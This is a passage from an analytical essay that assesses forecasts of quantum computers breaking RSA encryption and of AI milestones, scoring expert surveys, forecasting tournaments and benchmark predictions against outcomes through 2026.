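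The panel shrank from 32 experts to 26 between 2024 and 2025. In the extreme case where the six most sceptical members of the 2024 panel left and nobody else changed an answer, the ten-year range would have risen from 19–34% to 23–42%. At the upper end, that is about half of the actual increase. The experts who left may have held quite different views, but the example shows how much a small panel's estimate can change through turnover alone, without any news.

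The width of the answer ranges adds more noise. The "about 50%" answer covers everything from 30% to 70%, so an expert whose estimate rises from 29% to 31% moves up one answer, and that person's contribution to the upper average goes from 30% to 70%. With 26 experts, one such change adds 1.5 percentage points to the panel's figure. Mosca and Piani chose uneven ranges on purpose, because a risk manager cares more about the difference between 1% and 5% than between 30% and 35%. This is sensible for managing risk, but it makes yearly changes hard to interpret.

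Counting heads avoids some of these problems. In 2024, 10 of the 32 experts chose "about 50%" or higher for the next ten years, and in 2025, 13 of the 26 did. If both panels were random draws from a large group of experts whose views had not changed, a gap at least that large would appear about one time in seven. The panels overlap and aren't random, so this is only a rough guide. Together with the technical news it makes a real shift likely, but the 15-point jump is poor evidence of its size. (Ivezic says that the lower figure doubled from 14%. The 2024 edition gives 19%, and 14% was its upper figure for five years.)

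### The machine keeps getting smaller

While engineers tried to build larger quantum computers, theorists lowered their estimates of how large a machine would need to be to break encryption. In 2019 Craig Gidney of Google and Martin Ekerå of the KTH Royal Institute of Technology in Stockholm estimated that 20 million physical qubits could factor an RSA-2048 number in eight hours. That was already orders of magnitude below earlier estimates, according to Inside Quantum Technology's *New Study Shows How Quantum Computer Could Break 2048-bit RSA Encryption*. Gidney lowered the estimate to under a million in May 2025, building on work by Clémence Chevignard, Pierre-Alain Fouque and André Schrottenloher, who had reduced the number of logical qubits to 1,730.

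Two designs from 2026 lower the qubit estimate much further. The Pinnacle architecture needs fewer than 100,000 physical qubits, under what Ivezic calls aggressive assumptions. In October the French company Alice & Bob published a still lower figure in *Our estimate for factoring RSA-2048 with cat qubits* (2026). Ivezic (2026), in *Alice & Bob*, reports that this design needs 22,593 qubits and three days. The company's cat qubits are designed so that one of the two main kinds of error almost never happens, which reduces the error correction needed.

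| Estimate | Physical qubits | Running time | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gidney and Ekerå, 2019 | 20 million | 8 hours | Qubits interact only with their neighbours, and about one operation in 1,000 fails |
| Gidney, 2025 | Under 1 million | Under a week | The same error rate and layout |
| Pinnacle, 2026 | Under 100,000 | – | Newer codes, which usually need links between distant qubits |
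| Alice & Bob, 2026 | 22,593 | 3 days | Cat qubits that perform well in large numbers |

These figures don't all assume the same hardware, so they don't form a single trend. The first two assume roughly the same hardware, so the drop between them comes from better methods. The last two assume hardware that is harder to build or less proven, and each of their qubits may be more difficult to make. *Qubit Yield Is Missing From Headline CRQC Estimates* (Ivezic, 2026) points out that even Gidney's design assumes a grid with no defective qubits, while real chips have some.

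If the largest machines doubled in size every two years, a twentyfold cut in the number of qubits required would bring the date forward by a little over four doublings, or nearly nine years. A forecaster in 2019 who predicted hardware perfectly but assumed the requirement would stay at 20 million qubits would then have put the date that much too late, provided Gidney's newer estimate is right.

Some experts treated the number of physical qubits needed as roughly fixed. In the 2021 survey, the physicist Bill Coish wrote that more than 10 million would "almost certainly be necessary". John Martinis, who had led Google's quantum hardware team, said that companies like Google were talking about a million qubits in ten years, but that factoring needed about 30 million, so it would take "a bit longer". By Gidney's estimate, a million qubits would be enough, so Google would have a code-breaking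 machine in about 2031 if it kept to that schedule.

Others in that survey expected the requirement to fall. Dave Bacon suspected there would be breakthroughs in both algorithms and hardware within ten years. Ashley Montanaro expected much better error correction over the same period, and Andrea Morello thought that nobody had yet invented the most promising scheme. None of them said how large a reduction they expected. Respondents were asked for only one overall probability, so we can't tell how much each answer depended on better algorithms and how much on better machines.

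The jump in 2025 suggests that the panel as a whole had not allowed for enough progress of this kind. If the experts had already expected someone to cut the requirement to a million qubits around then, Gidney's paper would have given them little reason to raise their forecasts. But good hardware results came in the same period, and the surveys can't separate the two effects. Sevilla and Riedel's forecast more clearly has this weakness, because they extended trends in hardware alone. They could be right about the hardware and still give a date that is too late.

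Ivezic draws a stronger conclusion, that an annual opinion survey cannot keep up with new results. Pinnacle and several others came out within weeks after the 2025 survey closed. He prefers to track engineering measures, such as how many logical qubits a machine has and how many operations it can run. He also has a commercial interest, as the founder of a quantum consulting firm and the author of a competing method. His criticism of the survey's timing is fair, but turning a calculation of how many qubits are needed into a date still requires a forecast of when companies will be able to make them. Experts disagree most about that forecast.

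### What the 24-hour question misses

Gidney's 2025 design could take up to a week and Alice & Bob's takes three days, so either machine could break RSA-2048 and still miss the survey's one-day limit. In 2021 Mosca and Piani asked the experts whether allowing a month would change their answers. A few said it would make success within ten years much more likely. Others, including Daniel Gottesman, thought a machine that could do it in a day would soon follow one that took a month, since engineers would by then have solved most of the problems of scale. If they are right, the one-day limit delays the resolution date only slightly, but an attacker might be satisfied with a machine that takes a week.

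Quantum computers may break another encryption standard before RSA-2048. Much of today's internet traffic relies on elliptic-curve encryption, which Shor's method also breaks. Ivezic reports that breaking it takes roughly half as many physical qubits as breaking RSA at a comparable level of security. The survey doesn't cover elliptic-curve encryption.

The question also excludes mathematical attacks that need no quantum computer, including any that an AI system might find. None of the AI findings in the news so far is such an attack. At the end of November 2026, Anthropic published a theoretical attack that its model Claude had found on ML-KEM and ML-DSA, two of the standards meant to replace RSA. Eddy (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI quantum findings put future encryption under scrutiny*, describes it as an attack that would run on quantum computers, and Ferreira (2026), in *Anthropic paper leaves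 RSA encryption intact as global cybersecurity panic intensifies*, reports that RSA is unaffected.

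## The 2016 survey of AI researchers, ten years on

Most forecasts about quantum computers can't be checked yet, but a large set of forecasts about AI has just reached its target dates. In the spring of 2016, soon after AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, 352 AI researchers estimated when machines would be able to do 32 specific tasks. They expected AI to manage most of them within ten years. By early 2023, AI had done about as many of the tasks as the researchers had expected by then, but often different ones. By 2026, the researchers' largest errors were in mathematics.

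### What the survey asked

For *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, Grace, Salvatier and colleagues (2017) contacted 1,634 people who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences the year before the survey, and about a fifth replied. Each respondent was asked about a few randomly chosen tasks, so each task received between 24 and 52 forecasts. As in the 2023 survey, a task counted as "feasible" if a leading laboratory could achieve it within a year.

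As in 2023, one group gave dates for a 10%, 50% and 90% chance, and the other gave probabilities for 10, 20 and 50 years ahead. AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016) lists both groups' median answers. The first group's median date for a 50% chance was ten years away or less for 28 of the 32 tasks. The exceptions were translating a newly discovered language from a single document (20 years), writing a bestselling novel (30), matching the best students in the Putnam, an American university mathematics contest (35), and proving theorems that top journals would publish (50).

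The median forecast was exactly ten years for 15 of the tasks, including assembling any Lego set, winning a five-kilometre race with a two-legged robot and composing a hit song. So many identical round numbers suggest respondents were giving a rough impression of difficulty rather than working out a date.

### Ten tasks done, about nine expected

Patrick Levermore (2023) of Rethink Priorities graded the forecasts in February 2023, about six and a half years after the survey. Because a laboratory might need a year to do a feasible task, he compared what AI had publicly done by then with what the researchers had expected to be feasible after 5.5 years. He judged that AI had done 10 of the tasks, when the researchers had expected about 9, and calculated a Brier score of 0.21. The score would have been worse if every forecast time had been multiplied by 1.5 (0.27) or divided by 1.5 (0.29). He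 concluded that the experts were "in general pretty accurate".

For each task, Levermore estimated the probability at 5.5 years by rounding down to the last one the researchers had stated, or by using 10% if even the 10% date was still to come. For example, the researchers gave AI a 10% chance of writing simple Python programs within three years and a 50% chance within ten. A straight line between those points gives 24% at 5.5 years, but Levermore's rule gives 10%. Rounding down makes the researchers look more cautious than they were. Their rounded probabilities add up to 6.8 expected tasks, while straight lines between the stated points give 9.2.

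Levermore's rule has little net effect on the researchers' score, though he thought it made the score unfairly bad. It worsens their score on tasks that AI had done, such as Python, but improves it on tasks that AI had not done, such as beating the best human players of the video game Angry Birds, where it turns an 80% forecast into 50%. With straight lines instead, the overall score is 0.22. His finding about the overall pace also holds up, though by a smaller margin. The score becomes 0.23 with later dates and 0.25 with earlier ones.

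AI had done 10 of the 32 tasks, so someone who gave every task a 31% chance would have scored 0.215. The researchers' score of 0.21 is barely better, mainly because AI had done six tasks to which their rounded forecasts gave only a 10% chance. Those six account for more than two-thirds of their total error.

The researchers had some idea of which tasks would come first. When Levermore shuffled the dates among the tasks at random, the score rose to 0.31. But he shuffled them only once, and the average over all possible shuffles is about 0.27. About half of the researchers' advantage over that average comes from poker, the only task they thought 90% likely by then.

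### Errors in opposite directions

The numbers 10 and 9 are close because two large errors cancelled out. The table groups the tasks by type. Its expected numbers come from straight lines, and its outcomes come from Levermore's grades.

| Type of task | Tasks | Expected by February 2023 | Done |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, writing and code | 8 | 2.2 | 6 |
| Games and robots | 10 | 4.1 | 1 |
| Everything else | 14 | 2.8 | 3 |
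| All | 32 | 9.2 | 10 |

The researchers expected about four times as many successes in games and robotics as occurred, but only about a third as many in answering questions, writing and coding. A company relying on the survey would have prepared too early for household robots, and a school would probably have prepared too late for AI homework help.

This also explains why moving all the dates together made the score worse. Later dates would have improved the forecasts for games and robots but worsened those for writing and code, and earlier dates would have done the reverse. The test with a factor of 1.5 shows that the researchers had the average pace about right, but not that they were right about any particular kind of task.

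The researchers were also lucky in the grading date. The blogger Scott Alexander, in *Through a Glass Darkly*, credits ChatGPT with meeting five of the tasks when OpenAI released it in November 2022. By his dates, AI had done only five of the 32 tasks a month earlier, when the researchers' forecasts implied eight or nine. Graded then, the forecasts would have looked much too optimistic. Because one product accounts for five of the ten successes, they amount to far fewer than ten independent tests.

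### Disputed grades

Alexander graded the 2016 forecasts himself and concluded that the researchers had got the overall pace "just right". He counted six tasks that they had expected too early and six too late. His list of completed tasks matches Levermore's except that he adds writing a high-school history essay that would earn a high grade. A teacher had marked two of ChatGPT's history essays below average, although the task had seemed easy for it.

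These decisions matter because there are so few tasks. An earlier version of Levermore's post, *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 "Expert Survey on Progress in AI"*, gave a Brier score of 0.19. He then accepted that AI could explain its moves in computer games, which worsened the score to 0.21. Accepting the essay as well would raise it to 0.24. He also changed his mind about whether AI had beaten the best players of the strategy game StarCraft, but this didn't affect the score because a 50% forecast scores 0.25 either way. Two arguable grades can move the researchers from clearly better than a constant 50% forecast to almost no better.

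The wording of some tasks hardly fitted the technology that arrived. The Python task required a system to write a sorting program given only a description of a sorted list and some examples of lists being sorted. Language models are trained on many sorting programs, so whether they qualify depends on whether "given" covers the training data or only the request. Another task required a system to learn to sort lists much longer than any it trained on. One piece of evidence for that was an algorithm that sorted a billion numbers about three times as fast as a standard method, but the task did not require speed.

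### The forecasts after ten years

Levermore could not score the group that had answered with probabilities, because the first date they were asked about, ten years after the survey, did not arrive until mid-2026. The table shows grades for all 32 tasks as of December 2026. The number after each task is the median forecast, from the group that gave dates, of the years until an even chance of AI doing the task.

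| Type | Done | Doubtful | No public demonstration found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics and science | Putnam contest (35) | Publishable theorems (50), working out the physical laws of a virtual world (10) | – |
| Questions, writing and code | Factual questions (5), open-ended questions (10), questions with no settled answer (10), school essay (7), simple Python (10), explaining game moves (10) | Learning to sort long lists (5) | Bestselling novel (30) |
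| Language and speech | Amateur-level translation (7), transcription (10) | New language from subtitled films (10), new language from one document (20), reading aloud like an actor (10), telephone banking (6) | – |
| Images and video | Grouping unfamiliar objects (4.5), video from a new angle (10) | Recognising an object seen once (8) | – |
| Music | – | Top 40 song (10), song in a given artist's style (10) | – |
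| Games | Poker (3) | Unfamiliar game within ten minutes (10), all Atari games (10), half of Atari games after 20 minutes (5) | Go with a human amount of practice (8.5), StarCraft (5), Angry Birds (4) |
| Robots | – | Folding laundry at a shop worker's speed (5.5), five-kilometre race (10) | Any Lego set (10) |

That makes 12 tasks done, 15 doubtful and 5 with no public demonstration, so AI has done between 12 and 27 of the 32 tasks. Of the 28 tasks whose even-chance dates have passed, it has done between 11 and 24. The group that gave probabilities expected about 13 of the 32 to be done by now, and the group that gave dates expected about 18. Both forecasts fall between 12 and 27, so the count doesn't show that either group was wrong about the total.

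Many of the tasks are in doubt because nobody has run the test. A song can be "good enough" for the Top 40 but not get there for lack of publicity. DeepMind's program Agent57 beat the standard human scores on a set of 57 Atari games in 2020, but the survey's task covered "all Atari games", and there are many more than 57.

The individual forecasts can still be scored. The probability group's Brier score would be 0.24 if every doubtful task turned out the way the group thought more likely, and 0.39 if every one turned out the other way. Answering 50% every time would score 0.25, so even the better figure is hardly an improvement. That figure also assumes that AI still can't prove publishable theorems. If it can, the best possible score is 0.26.

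The strongest defence of the researchers rests on the definition of "feasible". Perhaps a leading laboratory could have built a champion at Angry Birds and StarCraft in a year but saw no reason to. If both count as feasible, the best score improves to 0.20. The argument is reasonable for Angry Birds, which has little commercial value, but weaker for StarCraft. DeepMind made a serious attempt at StarCraft in 2019, and its program outranked 99.8% of human players but did not clearly overtake the champions.

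### Mathematics came early and robots came late

Respondents who were asked for probabilities gave AI a 90% chance of beating the best Angry Birds players within ten years and a 5% chance of matching the best Putnam students. On the public evidence, both forecasts were wrong, since AI has matched the best Putnam students but has not beaten the best Angry Birds players.

AI's recent record in mathematics leaves little doubt that it has reached the Putnam milestone. AI contributed to the Riemann and Navier–Stokes proofs, and Planned Obsolescence's *hurtling through 2026* (2026) reports that several systems scored full marks at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2026. The researchers' even-chance date for the Putnam was 2051, which was at least 25 years too late.

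The forecast date for publishable theorems was 2066. Planned Obsolescence, a blog about AI progress, counted more than a dozen open questions that AI agents had settled by August 2026 with proofs that formal proof-checkers accepted. It remains doubtful whether AI has done what the survey described, which was to come up with the theorems as well as prove them, routinely and without help. The best-known results answer questions that mathematicians had posed long before. If AI meets the full definition soon, the forecast will have been about 40 years too late.

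AI's progress in mathematics also surprised the blog's author, who was forecasting less than a year ahead. In January 2026 the author gave AI about a 20% chance of writing, by the end of the year, a paper publishable in a top journal or conference in mathematics or theoretical computer science. By August the author thought AI had beaten that forecast "in spirit", though several readers doubted that AI agents could explain their own proofs well enough. Progress on games was only somewhat faster than the author had expected, and progress on making videos was roughly as expected.

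The forecasts about writing varied in accuracy. The researchers expected AI to write a school essay by 2023, which was about right, and AI could answer open-ended questions four years earlier than they expected. But AI does not seem close to writing a bestselling novel, and the blog's author still described AI agents' writing as poor in August 2026. For code, the survey asked only about short, simple programs. Alexander dates AI's ability to write these to 2021, five years before the median forecast.

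The researchers' forecast for poker was exactly right, but their forecasts for almost all the other games were too optimistic. General-purpose models have begun to play games they weren't trained on, with mixed results. In June 2026 Anthropic's model Fable finished Pokémon FireRed in about 50 hours of play, perhaps the pace of a ten-year-old. In the card game Slay the Spire 2, AI agents won six of ten runs at the easiest setting and none of 21 at a setting two steps harder. The survey's task was to match a beginner within ten minutes at a game picked at random, and neither result shows whether AI can do that.

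Robots have fallen furthest behind the forecasts. The researchers expected a robot to fold shirts as quickly as a shop worker by about the end of 2021. Even if a robot can do this now, that forecast was too early.

### How later surveys moved the dates

In the summer of 2022 the organisers repeated the survey with almost the same questions, keeping all 32 tasks, including some that AI had already done. AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) reports 738 responses, a response rate of 17%. The table compares the even-chance dates from the two surveys. These dates and the first six completion dates come from Alexander.

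| Task | Done | Forecast in 2016 | Forecast in 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winning the World Series of Poker | 2019 | 2019 | 2027 |
| Grouping unfamiliar objects | 2021 | 2020–21 | 2025 |
| Simple Python | 2021 | 2026 | 2025 |
| Open-ended questions | 2022 | 2026 | 2027 |
| Explaining game moves | 2022 | 2026 | 2031 |
| Questions with no settled answer | 2022 | 2026 | 2032 |
| Putnam contest | By 2026 | 2051 | 2027 |
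| Publishable theorems | Doubtful | 2066 | 2037 |

The first three tasks had been completed before the 2022 survey began, yet its respondents put them three to five years in the future. For example, the poker program Pluribus had beaten professionals, including a World Series of Poker champion, in 2019. Perhaps the respondents assumed that nobody would ask about a finished task and took the question to mean something harder. Alexander checked this explanation against the five tasks that ChatGPT could do about three months after the survey closed. The questions about those tasks were not trick questions, and the respondents had expected the tasks to take between four and ten years.

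His explanation is that people answer with a number of years rather than a date, so they keep saying "five to ten years" for a task that sounds moderately hard, no matter when they are asked. He compares this to Platt's Law, the writer Charles Platt's observation that forecasts always seem to put transformative AI about 30 years away. The median date moved by three years between the surveys. It would not have moved if the researchers had kept to their original dates, and it would have moved by six years if they had kept giving the same number of years. The 2016 forecasts may therefore have looked good because AI happened to manage many moderately hard tasks five to ten years later.

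Part of his case against the 2022 respondents is unfair. He counts nine tasks that came earlier than they expected and none that came later. But he was writing in 2023, and the dates by which they gave the tasks an even chance were all 2024 or later, so no task could yet have come later than expected. His better evidence is that the respondents had given eight of the nine less than a 10% chance of coming so soon, but ChatGPT accounts for five of the nine. He is also inconsistent about two tasks, transcription and video from a new angle, which he marks as done when grading the 2016 survey but not when grading the 2022 one.

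The 2022 respondents did far better on mathematics than their predecessors. They moved the date for the Putnam 24 years earlier, to within a year or so of the right date, and the date for publishable theorems 29 years earlier. Most of the other dates moved later, which made the forecasts worse for tasks that AI was about to do but better for tasks that it still hasn't done. Grace and colleagues compared 18 tasks across the surveys and found that the later respondents had moved 15 of them further into the future. Those respondents also gave a later date for automating the work of truck drivers.

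The 2023 survey took place almost a year after ChatGPT's release. Grace and colleagues report that 21 of the 32 dates moved earlier and 11 moved later, with an average shift of one year earlier. Among respondents who gave dates, the date for a bestselling novel moved about six years earlier, more than any other task, while the date for publishable theorems didn't change. Respondents seem to have been influenced by the fluent writing they had just seen, but the next major advance was in mathematics. They dated the poker task only about a year earlier than the 2022 group had, so they still placed it in the future.

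The same respondents changed their minds much more about human-level AI, which the survey defined as unaided machines doing every task better and more cheaply than people. The year by which respondents gave it an even chance moved only from 2061 to 2060 between 2016 and 2022, but by the autumn of 2023 it had moved 13 years earlier, to 2047. The organisers had widened the survey from two conferences to six, but respondents from the original two held very similar views to the rest, so the new sample doesn't explain the shift.

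Respondents seem unlikely to have built the general forecast up from the specific ones, since the specific dates moved by only a year on average. The general forecast is also much harder to check. The 2016 respondents gave human-level AI a 10% chance of arriving by 2025, and it did not arrive, which they had thought 90% likely. The 2023 respondents gave it a 10% chance by 2027.

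## Mathematical Olympiad gold and AI test scores

The AI researchers who answered the 2016 survey were furthest off on mathematics, which they thought AI would take decades to master. Forecasters in 2021 and 2022 made predictions for much nearer dates and still underestimated AI's progress in the subject. The typical participant in a large 2022 tournament gave AI less than a 10% chance of reaching gold-medal standard by 2025 at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best secondary-school students. Two AI systems reached that standard in July 2025. Forecasts of AI test scores have been more accurate since then, though mainly on tests where scores were already rising.

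### An early contest on test scores

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, organised a contest in which experienced forecasters predicted AI's best scores on several standard tests. One was MATH, a set of problems from school mathematics competitions. The best AI score at the time was about 7%, and the forecasters expected about 13% by the middle of 2022. At the end of June 2022 a Google model scored 50%, a gain of about 43 percentage points, when the forecasters had expected a gain of about 6.

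They were closer on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, where they expected about 57% and the best model reached about 67%. They overestimated progress in one area, image recognition that resists deliberate tampering.

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that AI experts and superforecasters both underestimated progress. It quotes Steinhardt's finding that results on tests such as MATH fell in "the far right tail" of what they had predicted. By the second year, machine-learning researchers were better calibrated, but superforecasters were still underestimating progress. Two years of forecasts on a few tests are weak evidence of a lasting difference between the groups.

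### How the 2022 tournament worked

Google published its MATH result just as the Forecasting Research Institute's tournament was starting. Participants could revise their forecasts until the end of October, so they had time to take the surprise into account.

Of the 169 participants, 89 were superforecasters and 80 were experts. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* lists 80 superforecasters and 89 experts. But an account Bridget Williams wrote with the institute reports that 89 superforecasters completed the opening survey, so there can't have been only 80.

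The institute's research director, Ezra Karger, describes the four stages in Rodriguez and Harris's *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (2024). Everyone began by forecasting alone. Superforecasters then worked in teams with other superforecasters, and experts with other experts. Next, the organisers merged these into mixed teams. Finally, each team saw the other teams' forecasts and could revise its own. Participants explained their reasoning throughout, and wrote more than five million words.

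The institute could not reward participants for correctly predicting human extinction, since no one would be left to collect the prize. Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* explains that it instead paid for things it could judge sooner, namely persuasive arguments, accurate forecasts of nearer events, and correct guesses about what other people would forecast.

Participants typically put in dozens of hours, according to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), but many didn't finish. A comment below the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* gives dropout rates of 19% for superforecasters and 51% for experts. The experts were also an unusual sample to begin with. About 42% had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, which gives a lot of attention to AI risk, compared with 9% of the superforecasters.

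Some of the experts may not have known much about AI. Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster whose account Astral Codex Ten quotes, did not notice anyone with substantial expertise in machine learning, though he met only a small fraction of the participants. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* reports that only nine AI specialists forecast when advanced AI would arrive. If about as many answered the Olympiad question, one or two people could have noticeably changed the experts' figure.

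### What the Olympiad result shows

The table gives the probabilities each group assigned to the actual outcomes of the four main AI questions, as the Forecasting Research Institute reports them. QuALITY is a test of understanding long passages of text. The last column divides the experts' probability by the superforecasters'.

| AI result | Superforecasters | Domain experts | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
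| Olympiad gold by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% | 3.7 |
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% | 2.3 |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25.0% | 3.5 |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% | 2.2 |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% | |

The Olympiad ratio of 3.7 is a likelihood ratio. A reader who had thought the two groups' forecasts equally credible should now give the experts' forecast a 79% chance (3.7 / 4.7) of being the better one. A reader who had trusted the superforecasters four times as much should now trust the two about equally. Both groups still did worse than a forecast of 50%, which would have had a squared error of 0.25, compared with 0.84 for the experts and 0.95 for the superforecasters.

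The result was also very close, as OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's systems each scored 35 points out of 42, exactly the minimum for a gold medal. A year earlier, DeepMind's system had missed gold by one point. If both systems had scored one point less in 2025 and no other had reached gold, the evidence would have favoured the superforecasters, but only by a ratio of 0.977 / 0.914, or 1.07. This event alone therefore can't show which group understands AI progress better.

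The experts did better on the other three questions too. Multiplying the four ratios gives about 65, which would be strong evidence if the questions were independent. But all four depended on how quickly language models improved. If the results of each pair have a correlation of 0.5, the four questions provide about as much evidence as 1.6 independent ones, and the combined ratio falls to roughly 5.

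The groups' expectations may not have differed much either. If both groups had bell-shaped forecasts with the same spread, the experts' forecast for MATH would have to be centred only about half a standard deviation higher to give the actual score a 21% chance instead of 9%. That would fit another of the tournament's findings, which Astral Codex Ten quotes, that the groups' forecasts of 2030 scores on the same three tests barely differed.

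At least one AI forecast was probably out of date before the tournament ended. The superforecasters' median estimate for the cost of the most expensive AI training run by 2024 was $35 million. A leak in 2023 put the cost of training GPT-4 at $63 million, and OpenAI had finished training it in August 2022. As with quantum computers, forecasters can't account for a result that its owner keeps secret.

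### Yudkowsky and Christiano

Two prominent writers on AI risk, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano, had already made an informal bet on Olympiad gold. The bet came out of an argument in late 2021 about how AI would improve. Christiano, who had led a safety team at OpenAI, expected fairly smooth trends, and Yudkowsky expected more sudden jumps. They looked for an event to which they would give different odds and settled on the Olympiad. Christiano put the chance of gold by 2025 below 8%, and Yudkowsky put it above 16%.

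Yudkowsky won against Christiano, with a likelihood ratio of at least 2. Someone who had thought their forecasts equally likely to be better would now give Yudkowsky's at least a two-thirds chance. His squared error was at most 0.71, lower than that of Christiano or either tournament group, though he seems to have thought gold unlikely.

The bet is weaker evidence about their underlying disagreement. DeepMind had narrowly missed gold in 2024, so gold in 2025 was not much of a jump. Christiano had also given AI a 4% chance of solving the hardest problem in any of the contests up to 2025, and both systems that reached the gold standard in 2025 failed to solve that year's last problem.

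### Where the experts did worse

Both groups were too optimistic about green technology, and here the experts' errors were larger. The experts' median forecast for the 2024 cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity was $3.50 per kilogram, and the superforecasters' was $4.50. The actual cost was $7.50. The experts predicted that machines would capture 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide directly from the air in 2024, and the superforecasters predicted 0.32 million. The actual amount was 0.01 million tonnes.

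The experts therefore expected faster change than the superforecasters in both fields, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate technology. The two fields had different domain experts, so this pattern need not reflect anyone's general optimism about technology. But it is a reason not to treat the AI results as proof that experts are better informed.

On the 38 questions resolved by mid-2025, the two groups were about equally accurate. The gap between the most and least accurate groups of participants was 0.18 standard deviations, small enough to be due to chance. Educated members of the public did far worse, scoring 1.82 standard deviations below the typical participant.

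Individual superforecasters and experts still failed to beat two simple rules, "no change" and trend extrapolation. Many of the questions were about quantities that change slowly or unlikely events that didn't happen, such as attacks with biological weapons. On the AI questions, though, "no change" would have done very badly.

Taking the median of the participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. The median was probably more accurate than a forecast of "no change", though the evidence is weak, and it was no more accurate than trend extrapolation. Combining forecasts works because some people guess too high and others too low, so their errors partly cancel. It helps much less when most people err in the same direction, as they did on AI.

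### No guide to the next century

The institute had hoped that the resolved questions would show whose long-run forecasts to trust. AI experts had put the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100 at 3%, and superforecasters at 0.38%. But participants' accuracy on the 38 questions had almost no correlation with their views on any long-run risk.

This may be because people who were more worried about AI and people who were less worried made similar forecasts for the next few years. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that the people most concerned about AI made extreme forecasts for the long run but not for the short run. If both groups expected similar test scores in 2024, the actual scores from that year can't show which group is right about 2100.

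They differed more about what capable AI would do to the world. AI experts gave a 25% chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in some year before 2100, while superforecasters gave 2% to 3%. Karger and colleagues found that after four months of discussion, neither side had materially changed the other's mind. One participant blamed the format, in which people replied to each other's written comments at different times, and had wanted calls where they could examine each other's assumptions. Another said they often waited more than a week for feedback and by then had forgotten almost everything except their own notes.

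### A closer set of forecasts

Around the start of 2025, the website AI Digest asked its readers to forecast how AI would change by the end of the year. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, analysed the 421 responses. The respondents were mostly early in their careers and expected rapid change. Half expected human-level AI by 2030, as the surveys of AI researchers define it. Three-quarters thought there was more than a 10% chance that it would lead to an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction.

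The table shows the median forecasts. In the last column, 1 would mean that the respondents predicted the size of the change exactly.

| Measure | Start | Forecast | Outcome | Predicted change ÷ actual change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research problems; 1 is a human expert's result) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 0.9 |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% | 1.0 |
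| OSWorld (simple tasks on a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 0.7 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% | 1.8 |
| Combined annual revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 0.4 |

The median forecast was more accurate than a forecast of "no change" on every line. The benchmark forecasts were good, though a couple of the close matches are less certain than they look. The RE-Bench outcome covers only five of the test's seven problems, and newer models that nobody had tested on it might have done better. The median also hides individual mistakes, such as predictions of RE-Bench scores above 1.82, roughly the highest achievable score.

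Outside the benchmarks the respondents did worse. Part of the error on revenue came from the starting figure, which the survey had taken from August 2024 for OpenAI. By the end of that year the three companies' combined rate was about $6.4 billion. But many respondents expected revenue to double or triple in a year, and it grew 4.8 times, so even the right starting figure would have left them well short. They also expected 2% of Americans to name technology as the country's most important problem, up from about 0.4%. The actual figure was about 0.6%, and here "no change" would have been much closer. (The survey's questions on a cybersecurity test and OpenAI's own risk ratings had mixed results.)

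Respondents who expected human-level AI by 2030 tended to predict higher test scores than those who expected it later, but they were no more accurate. As in the 2022 tournament, the short-run results did not show whose long-run view was better.

### A panel that answers every month

In mid-2025 the Forecasting Research Institute started a monthly survey, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which it plans to run for three years. The panel has more than 300 experts, 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public. Because the same people keep answering, the institute can see who changes their mind and, eventually, who was right.

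The panel's forecast for the hard section of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, failed almost at once. In November and December 2025, the median expert expected the best AI score to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. A reader pointed out that the section had only 15 problems. The previous best models had each solved one and GPT-5.2 solved five, so a few lucky answers could change the score substantially. But a model with a true success rate of 14% would solve five or more only about one time in twenty.

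The panel also forecast a measure from METR, an organisation that tests AI models. METR estimates how long a skilled person would need for the software tasks that an AI can complete 80% of the time. On April 20, 2026, the longest such time was 1.5 hours. The median expert predicted 3.4 hours by the end of the year, and the median superforecaster 3.5. On May 8, while the survey was still open, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Mythos, which scored 3.1 hours. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* notes that this was already within the range of the median forecasts, with more than seven months left in the year.

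The experts' forecast implied that the time would double about every seven months. That matched the average pace METR had measured since 2019, but since 2024 the doubling time had been closer to four months. The choice of trend mattered as much here as it did in Go, because continuing the faster trend from 1.5 hours would have given a forecast of about 6.4 hours by December.

The same experts did not expect AI to reach eight hours until about 2030. Going from 3.4 hours to 8 takes one and a quarter doublings, so they seem to have expected progress to slow to about one doubling every three years. The superforecasters had been more cautious about AI than the experts in 2022, but on this question they expected faster progress and said 2028.

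The panel's forecast for the Millennium Prize problems also looks too low. In 2025 the median expert gave AI a 10% chance of solving or substantially helping to solve one by 2027. If the question's judges accept either of the autumn 2026 proofs, the forecast's squared error will be 0.81. The panel's forecasts for later years, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040, imply a 50% chance by about 2037. That is about 13 years earlier than the date in the 2023 survey of AI researchers, but the panel's question was easier because substantial help from AI also counted.

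### Better forecasters or better trends?

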